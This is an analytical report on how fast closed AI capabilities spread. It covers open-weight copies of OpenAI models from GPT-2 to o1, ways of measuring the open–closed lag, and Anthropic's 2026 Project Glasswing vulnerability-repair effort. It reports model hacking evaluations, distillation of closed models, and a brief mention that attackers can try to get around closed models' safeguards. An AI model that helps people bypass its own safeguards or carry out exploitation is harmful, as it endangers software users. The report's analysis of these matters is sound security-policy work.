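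The usual argument for keeping flaws secret is that others rarely rediscover them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if this is true, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose flaws. Ablon and Bogart add that if a program has many other flaws, fixing one protects its users only slightly. Disclosure is also risky because it tells attackers where to look. Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, quotes a passage saying that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after it becomes public.

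Trey Herr drew the opposite conclusion from the July 2017 figures. He told CyberScoop that if rediscovery is that common, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more strictly. The revised rate weakens this argument a little. The Shadow Brokers leak is a stronger argument, because rediscovery usually exposes one flaw at a time, while a thief can take much of an agency's collection at once and publish it before anyone has a patch. A bigger collection means more damage from such a leak, even if others rarely find the flaws independently.

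A time limit on keeping flaws secret would reduce that damage. One team of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were satisfied if an exploit worked for at least twelve months, and according to the survival table, about four in five flaws would stay secret that long. But the security specialists Matt Tait and Dave Aitel objected when civil liberties groups proposed a package of reforms that included disclosing every flaw after a short time, calling the package "a mindbogglingly terrible idea". Disclosing a flaw can also reveal how an agency operates. That risk may be worth taking for a flaw in Windows, which much of the agency's own country uses, but less so for a flaw in equipment that only a few foreign targets use.

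## Copies of closed language models since 2019

Building a large language model takes deliberate and expensive effort, whereas two people can find the same software flaw by chance. The developer has computers adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program predicts text well. The developer of a closed model sells access to it over the internet and keeps the weights private. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. Open-weight models took between four months and two years to match four well-known closed models from OpenAI. We know of no dated forecast of any of these copies, so we can measure the lead times but can't calculate error ratios. People did later forecast the general gap between closed and open models.

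### GPT-2 and two students

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write a coherent page of text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was releasing a much smaller version but withholding the full model, the training code and the training data because people might use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI expected others to copy GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many could do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the risks. It didn't estimate how much time researchers would have, but promised to discuss the decision again in six months.

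In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full model, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a copy of the same size. They wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modeling could do the work. The team adapted published code from Grover, a similar model, and followed OpenAI's description to rebuild the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. On most standard tests, the copy predicted text about as well as GPT-2.

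Other groups had already copied GPT-2 without releasing their copies. OpenAI said in August 2019 that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, who planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Leahy's account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, shows that copying even a published method required some tacit knowledge, because he had to solve undocumented problems with Google's AI chips by trial and error. OpenAI's technical lead was therefore probably shorter than six months, and the rest of the delay came from rivals who chose not to publish.

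OpenAI had hoped for this restraint. On the day of the announcement, Miles Brundage of its policy team said in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* that the company was trying to set an "explicit norm" of weighing misuse before publication. Several laboratories did hold back their larger models. But one dissenting group is enough to end such an arrangement, and the Brown University team openly disagreed. They argued that large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed them too.

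### What OpenAI did with nine months

OpenAI released bigger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger models with four research institutions. Researchers at Cornell found that people rated the full model's news stories 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next smaller version. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away. A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it produced consistent propaganda for four ideologies.

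OpenAI also worked on detection. Its first simple detector was right 88 percent of the time on text from the smallest model but only 74 percent on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50. By November a better detector reached about 95 percent, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9 percent. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, a detector that is wrong about 5 percent of each kind catches 95 of those but also flags 495 that people wrote, so about five out of six accusations are false. Accuracy also fell when someone had trained the model further on a particular kind of text, such as product reviews.

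The delay therefore produced a better description of the problem but no adequate defense, though little defense turned out to be needed. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". The people who discussed misuse on public forums knew little about the technology, though governments and organized criminals would have been much harder to observe. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses a retrospective by Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, who compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Willison noted that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $20 by then.

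Solaiman and colleagues concluded that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions. This was also true in February, when OpenAI withheld the full model but published a paper disclosing most of the method.

### GPT-3 and the price of computing

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 and sold access to it. According to Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, the British laboratory DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months but kept it closed. The first open equivalent, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. Meta's paper, *OPT* (2022), described the model as "comparable to GPT-3" and said that researchers couldn't properly study models they could reach only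 through a company's service.

Even 23 months may understate GPT-3's lead, because researchers had to ask Meta for the largest OPT model, and some thought it noticeably worse than GPT-3 at useful tasks. In November 2022, thirty months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90 percent confident that nobody could freely download a model that was uncontroversially better. GPT-3's lead was therefore seven months over a rich rival and two years or more over everyone else.

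Computing explains most of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that all the project's computing, including failed attempts, cost $49 million. Meta spent about $6 million on OPT, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, also tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded. After computing, the biggest obstacle was finding people who had trained large models before. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles because data was comparatively cheap and most of the ideas were public.

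The richest laboratories, such as DeepMind and Google, already had the engineers, data and computers, but Cottier thinks they hadn't realized how useful such a large model would be until they saw OpenAI's paper. He guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, it would have taken another six months (plausibly one to eighteen) for anyone else to discover a comparable model or the scaling laws behind it, which predict how models improve with size. Complete secrecy about GPT-3 would thus have delayed the strongest rivals somewhat, but probably by less than the cost of computing delayed the others.

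### GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without revealing its size or how it had trained it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to match GPT-4 on this test. It came out in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4.

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI hid this reasoning from users, which also prevented others from training a copy on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 130 days after the o1 preview. DeepSeek already had a strong ordinary model, V3, and only had to add the reasoning. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models, and if that is right, R1 was partly an aided copy. Still, OpenAI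 could not sell o1 without revealing that longer reasoning worked.

R1 did not match o1 in every respect. It scored lower than o1 on WeirdML, and so did an improved version released in May 2025, more than eight months after the o1 preview.

| Closed model | First shown | Open model that matched it | Lead time | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Published paper and code |
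| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Published paper, plus costly computing |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | Existence proof and Meta's own research |
| o1 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months, over 8 on WeirdML | Existence proof, possibly distillation |

These lead times start when OpenAI showed each model to the public, so they exclude the earlier months when only OpenAI had the model. Cottier thinks OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper about four months earlier than it did.

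### How to measure the lag

Since 2024 there have been too many models to match up one by one, so analysts compare scores on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. They find the date when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines the lag as the time since that date. By this method, on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

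The lag depends heavily on when the analyst measures it. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

The choice of closed model matters even more. If one closed model scores 50 in January, another scores 70 in October, and an open model scores 52 in November, Raschka's method gives a lag of one month, because October's model was the first closed one to reach 52. But January's model had no open equal for ten months, and the open model is still 18 points below October's. This is why Raschka finds that Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at release, although GPT-4 had gone unmatched for sixteen months on WeirdML. A company that wants to know how long a new model will stay ahead needs to know how long earlier models went unmatched.

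The research group Epoch AI counts back to the latest closed model that the open one has caught up with, which would give ten months in the invented example. It first estimated an average lag of three months, using its own index of many benchmarks. The later version, *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, counts an open model as caught up if chance variation in the tests could explain its lower score. The average lag is six months if the open model must score higher. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using tests by the evaluation group METR that measure the length of task a model can complete half the time.

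| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, same day | 177 days |
| *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* | Average on Epoch's index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |

All of these figures rest on benchmarks, which developers can train for. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, or developers can train it on very similar ones, and its score then rises faster than its ability. By mid-2026 open models were about eight to ten months behind closed ones on tests with private questions but only four to six months behind on public tests, so part of the progress on public tests probably came from preparation for them. Some of the difference may have another cause. Researchers who want to keep their questions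 private often run open models through outside companies, whose faulty setups can lower the scores. The gap also varies by skill, and Barry puts it at six to seven months for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

A fixed set of benchmarks is also unreliable for comparing models over long periods. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that each benchmark is designed to separate the models of its time. Once every good model gets nearly all the answers right, the test can't show a gap. A test that is too hard for older models can't compare them reliably either, because their scores are mostly luck. *How far behind is open-source AI?* excluded a small model from early 2024 because a modern index ranked it above open models that were plainly stronger.

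Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agentic (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), and use different benchmarks for each. In each era, a closed laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out how it did so. They find that open models took half as long to catch up with the first closed model of each era as they had in the era before. This is close to what the holder of a technology wants to know, but three eras give only two halvings, and the models and tests were chosen partly by judgment. A copy that matches a closed model on tests may also still be of little use to customers. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas the open models of summer 2026 could do much of the paid coding work that closed models did.

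### Forecasts of the gap

Sam Altman's 2023 remark about start-ups can't be scored, but Cottier's late 2022 forecast can, because it had a time limit. Cottier gave a 70 percent chance that for the next five years at least one developer would both want to spread its models and be able to match the best language models within a year. Meta took sixteen months to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, so on a strict reading the forecast had failed by the spring of 2024. Since then open developers have mostly stayed within a year. Cottier described what would happen well, but the one-year limit was slightly too short.

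Jamie Dborin made the most precise forecast, half in jest, on June 22, 2026. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) plotted the lag on one popular index and fitted a straight line that reached zero on December 3. Raschka published the figure of 93 days on that date. The error ratio is just under 1 so far, because Dborin's 164 days have only now run out, and it will fall until an open model catches up. For now, a better measure of the forecast is the size of the gap, which was three months rather than the zero Dborin projected.

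Assuming no change would have worked much better than the straight line. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the best open model 3.4 months behind, close to Raschka's 3.1 months in December, although the two used different indexes. Dborin had also averaged 18 benchmarks and found a flat lag of just under five months, which was a good reason not to rely on the straight line. The lag on a single index varies widely, from a high of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 to a low of 2.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a line fitted to it depends a lot on where it starts.

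In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in the summer of 2027. That projection is unreliable, because a closed laboratory can break such a trend with a single new method, as OpenAI did with o1.

### How the secrets get out

Published papers were the biggest help to the early copies. Cottier describes a cascade in which rivals use published data, tools and smaller models to build the large model that its developer withheld. Cottier also estimates that knowing GPT-3's training settings saved a copier about 8 percent of the computing cost.

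Even when a company stops publishing its methods, employees who leave take their experience of training large models with them. Cottier ranked that experience as the second-biggest barrier for copiers of GPT-3. Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Researchers also left Meta to start the French company Mistral. A model's weights can also leak. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted version, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

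A rival can distill a closed model without an insider's help by sending it many questions, saving the answers, and training its own model to give similar ones. The answers serve as examples that the rival would otherwise have to get from experts or by costly trial and error. The rival still needs a capable model to train, and that model learns only what the answers show, so OpenAI had reason to hide o1's reasoning. A developer can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, but can't rule it out while selling the model to the public. Cloutier and colleagues think distillation is one reason "nothing stays secret forever".

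Cottier judged that publicity about GPT-3's abilities, which showed that such a model was possible, sped up the copies most, ahead of free computing and open-source tools. A company that wants customers has to publicize its model's abilities itself.

A rival using any of these routes still needs the computers. The students who copied GPT-2 needed $50,000 worth of computing. Cottier estimated that only three to seven laboratories in the world had the skill and equipment to copy GPT-3 on a total budget of about $2 million, but that about four people with two years of experience between them could do it with $10 million. Copying a given model gets cheaper every year as chips and methods improve. A better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data would by itself have cut the cost of a GPT-3 equivalent to about a third.

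Secrecy can protect better methods of this kind, which are valuable because a rival with fewer chips can make up part of the difference by learning them. They are also the easiest part of the lead to lose, since an employee can take them to another company. If a forecaster overestimates how much computing a rival needs, the rival may catch up sooner than forecast, as the Soviet Union did after the CIA overestimated its shortage of uranium.

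## Claude Mythos Preview and the software repairs of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts. The company withheld it from general release and gave access to about fifty organizations so that they could repair their software before a rival built a similar model. OpenAI had mostly used the months it withheld GPT-2 to study how people might misuse the model, whereas Anthropic used its lead to get software repaired. Anthropic also published running totals, so we can check how many flaws software makers had fixed by the time an open-weight model caught up.

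### What Anthropic kept back

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance. Anthropic feared what would happen if criminals or hostile governments could do the same, and wanted better safeguards before it sold models this capable.

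Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan for using the model defensively. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and over forty other organizations that maintain important software got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the company expanded the project in June. In October, Anthropic began letting vetted security professionals apply for similar access to newer models.

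Anthropic withheld the model but announced it, which showed rivals that such a model was possible. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that a draft announcement had leaked two weeks earlier through a misconfigured publishing system. It also notes that the model's hacking ability came from the same general improvements that every other large laboratory was pursuing. Rivals could therefore expect to reach the same ability by continuing their existing work, without discovering a special method.

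### "Something like six months"

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate." It added that securing the world's software might take years, while AI would probably advance a good deal within months. Anthropic evidently expected others to catch up before the repairs were complete, but it gave no date, so its forecast has no error ratio.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up with "the foundation models" in finding bugs. After that, he predicted, every ransomware gang would be able to find and use flaws without leaving traces for the police. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and block the customer, but nobody can do this when a criminal runs the model on their own computer.

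It isn't clear which models Stamos expected the open ones to match. "Foundation models" could mean the closed models on sale in April, Mythos Preview itself, or whichever closed models were best when the six months ended. His forecast covered only finding flaws, while Anthropic's main claims about Mythos Preview also included exploiting them.

### A closed rival within weeks

OpenAI almost immediately had a model that was comparable on at least some tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* reported that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview, and described this as a sign that Mythos was part of a general advance.

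In harder tests in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5. AISI used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into over many steps. The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. The newer Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower.

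Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons for the conflicting results. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a stronger version. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the first benchmarks, which hid the difference between them.

Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single index and drew a trend line through the scores since early 2025. The stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Both models appeared in April, so GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos Preview by roughly four months of ordinary progress. The size of this lead is uncertain because Epoch's 90 percent ranges overlap, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

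The index mostly measures how well a model exploits flaws that someone has already described. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws, which is the skill Stamos's forecast covered. The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw is easier once someone has located it, so this doesn't prove that those models could have found the flaws by searching whole programs. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws "just not true".

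### Open-weight models catch up

In July AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

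If that lag had also applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have arrived between August and November. AISI did not make this forecast, and it warned that the July results could not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Uren (2026) argued in Lawfare in June that the progress of open models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot.

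The next strong open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave some reason to doubt this. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent overall in a joint British and American test, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The official account is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most serious outcome in one exploit benchmark was complete takeover of the target, which Kimi K3 achieved in none of 41 cases, while the best models averaged 20.

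The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain such a weak result from an otherwise strong model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of hacking. If Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, the filters slowed copying as well as misuse. But nobody has shown that it did, and any protection against copying was brief.

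In October Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company said it had removed hacking data before publishing the weights. The weights came out on November 4. A month later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The two did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defenses than the old ones, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro could clearly still hack despite the data removal, which fits Anthropic's explanation that hacking skill comes largely from general skill in programming and reasoning. Moonshot had good reason to keep that general skill.

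Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so an open model that matches Mythos 5 probably matches Mythos Preview too, at least in simulated attacks. The open model's weights became public 211 days after the April announcement.

| What open models had to match | Evidence | Date | Error ratio for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models already on sale in April | GLM-5.2 equals Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks | June 2026 | 2.2–3.3 |
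| Mythos Preview | Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Mythos 5 on three ranges | Weights public November 4, 2026 | About 0.9 |
| The best closed models at the time | Open models still behind | Not by December 8, 2026 | Below 0.75 |

The middle row is the fairest reading of the forecast, because Stamos was commenting on Mythos Preview. It makes the forecast a good one, too short by only about a month. But the evidence is about carrying out attacks rather than finding bugs. If open models could already find bugs nearly as well as Mythos Preview in April, as AISLE's claim suggests, Stamos overestimated how much time defenders had.

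Benchmark scores support a similar conclusion, but the date remains uncertain. On October 16, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rated Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model on its hacking index, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from mid-October dates those closed models to between mid-March and mid-April, around the Mythos announcement, but counting back from GLM-5.3's release dates them earlier, before Anthropic had shown Mythos Preview to the public.

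The ranges are easier than most real targets. AISI noted in July that they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But its researchers had not tried to get the best performance from the open models, so it had probably underestimated them slightly. A long attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model.

### Thirty-eight thousand candidates

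The partners found flaws quickly. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that the project had uncovered more than 10,000 serious flaws in about its first month. Repairs are harder to count, and the best public figures cover only flaws that Anthropic's own models found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied the first of these figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

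| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of repairs rose more than sixfold, and the number of reported flaws not yet repaired tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four more years to fix the flaws they already knew about. The backlog may be somewhat less serious than these figures suggest, since repairs take time and some of the reports were only days old in November.

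The reports covered a small part of what the models had found. By November the models had listed 37,966 suspected flaws, none of which a human had checked before listing. Six outside security firms review them for Anthropic, reproducing each flaw, judging its severity and writing a report for the software's maintainers. The firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

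The firms are checking candidates far more slowly than the models find them. By August 26 the firms had checked 5,008, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), so they got through about 20 a day that autumn. In roughly the same two months, the models added almost 12,000. At 20 a day, the firms would need more than four years to check the remaining 31,590, even if the models found nothing new.

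Anthropic has partly avoided the bottleneck by sending findings directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports this way, and some may be false alarms. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, now have to check them.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Glasswing* that since late October they have accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what they call an "avalanche" from all sources. Few programs have had as many security reviews as curl, so other projects probably benefit more from the reports. But the models seem to exaggerate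 severity in general. Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings.

Anthropic's spending was better suited to finding flaws than to getting them fixed. It offered 25 times as much in model usage credits as it donated to open-source groups. The credits can pay for finding flaws and writing patches, but they can't pay maintainers to read, test and release those patches. Anthropic's policy is to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle, which is considerate but leaves some confirmed flaws open longer because the people who could fix them haven't been told.

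### 217 repairs or 629

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, counted only 217 repairs in November and called this "a staggering failure". It counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, where each flaw first appears only as a hash, which hides the details but can later prove that nobody has changed them. Anthropic's own total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen compared the two counts and found that the 217 are part of the 629.

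The larger figure, 629, is the better measure of repairs to open-source software, though it is only about an eighth of 5,087. Neither figure includes the flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and the other partners found and fixed in their own products, because they don't report those to Anthropic's ledger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) suggests how large the private repairs could be. The 18,000 figure covers only Anthropic's own systems and is almost 29 times the public total, although an "issue" can be much less serious than a flaw in software that millions of people use.

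Other records show part of the private work. Epoch AI found that 21 large organizations published 142 percent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. Organizations usually publish a flaw in their own product along with a fix, so many of these flaws had probably been repaired. Epoch cautioned that the increase may reflect the money spent on searching for flaws as much as the ability of Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks, a security company among the partners, claimed that the new models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

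Schneier found the early figures "fishy" and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger has resolved some of these doubts, but outsiders still can't check the partners' results or tell how many users have installed the patches. Users who haven't installed a patch remain vulnerable. WannaCry, for example, spread two months after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used.

A published fix can also help attackers. In late October, only half a year after the Mythos announcement, Epoch reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. Each exploit cost about $1,000. Defenders who use AI to find flaws faster therefore need to deliver updates faster too.

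### Did others find the same flaws?

The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September 8 and November 2 because Anthropic found and marked many repeats among its own reports. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck, which also pointed out the rise, wrongly concluded that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

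Anthropic treats flaws differently if outsiders already knew about them. Some are among the entries it has withdrawn, which rose from 245 to 419, but those entries also include findings it simply retracted, so the ledger doesn't show exactly how many flaws were rediscovered. The repeated findings show that Anthropic's models often find the same bug more than once, which makes it more plausible that a rival's model would find it too.

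Anthropic's change of disclosure policy is better evidence. The company has given software makers 90 days before publishing a flaw, but from January 2027 it will give them 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic is seeing more rediscovery as models improve and no longer expects a reported flaw to stay private for months. Anthropic gave no rate, so we can't compare this with the rediscovery rates measured in 2017. But the shorter deadline brings complaints and creates more work for maintainers, who are already behind, so the company would have little reason to adopt it if it weren't worried about rediscovery.

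The Decoder describes a case in which several groups agreed to keep a flaw private while they prepared a fix. Within hours, other people had independently found and published the same kind of flaw. No patch was ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. One case is weak evidence about the average, but it shows why a 90-day deadline can be far too long.

### Black October

In October 2026 so many serious attacks and flaws came to light that the security industry named the month "Black October". On October 21 the security company Wiz disclosed flaws that its researchers had found with the help of AI in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. The flaws were about ten years old, according to Lake's *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (2026). Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking*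 (2026) reports that attempts to exploit them rose from thousands to millions within hours, and that four European governments took some websites offline as a precaution. Five days after the disclosure, the American cybersecurity agency confirmed that attackers were using the flaws and gave civilian agencies three days to fix their systems.

By then, Project Glasswing had been running for more than six months, and these flaws were in some of the most widely used open-source software. The delay had not been long enough to rid even the most important targets of flaws. But defenders found these flaws first, and attackers had to wait for the disclosure.

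The month's biggest theft is weaker evidence about AI. On October 29 thieves took about $6 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korean government hackers, which North Korea denies. The thieves tricked employees with fake job interviews, an old method. Global Rift cites the Atlantic Council's finding of "no public evidence" that they used AI to break in. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, later said the thieves had used AI to study parts of Binance's source code, cutting months of work to a day. He also said the theft "could have been prevented" and blamed complacency.

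Reuters asked 16 security companies whether attacks had increased. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) gives the answers:

| Company | What it saw in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many emergency requests from regular clients |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than double its 2026 monthly average |
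| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but severe breaches steady |
| Sophos and Huntress | No change from a year earlier |

The figures suggest a real but uneven increase. Companies that respond to emergencies will notice a surge more than those that monitor many customers all year. The increase apparently affected a ransomware gang too. When one of Sygnia's clients tried to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was "too busy currently" and asked the client to wait.

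*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists 177 attacks from January to mid-November 2026 that used or probably used AI, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 79 of the 177, up from 13 of the 80. Reporters and security companies paid more attention to AI in 2026, so the true increase may be smaller.

*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts blamed the new models for the October attacks. The experts may be right, but an open copy of Mythos Preview can't have been the main cause, because Moonshot didn't publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until November 4. In October, attackers had weaker open models such as GLM-5.3, and closed models whose safeguards they could try to get around. Most of the failures that Global Rift describes were ordinary, such as stolen passwords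 and software that nobody had updated.

### Would an open release in April have done harm?

Epoch recounts that some skeptics of the restrictions argued that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at hacking, yet its launch had caused no catastrophe. VulnCheck's figures from November also look reassuring. It has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two.

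Neither argument shows that an open release would have been safe. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI can monitor its customers, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model. It was also weaker at exploiting flaws than the version of Mythos Preview that the partners used. Most of the 442 flaws come from a process designed to release a patch before attackers learn of the flaw, so few attacks are expected if the process works. The low number of attacks doesn't show what attackers would have done with the same model if the software's makers had received no warning.

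Epoch AI took a middle view in June. It thought that if such abilities became widely available, software makers would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The rush to exploit PHP in October supports this, although nobody has shown how many of those attempts relied on AI.

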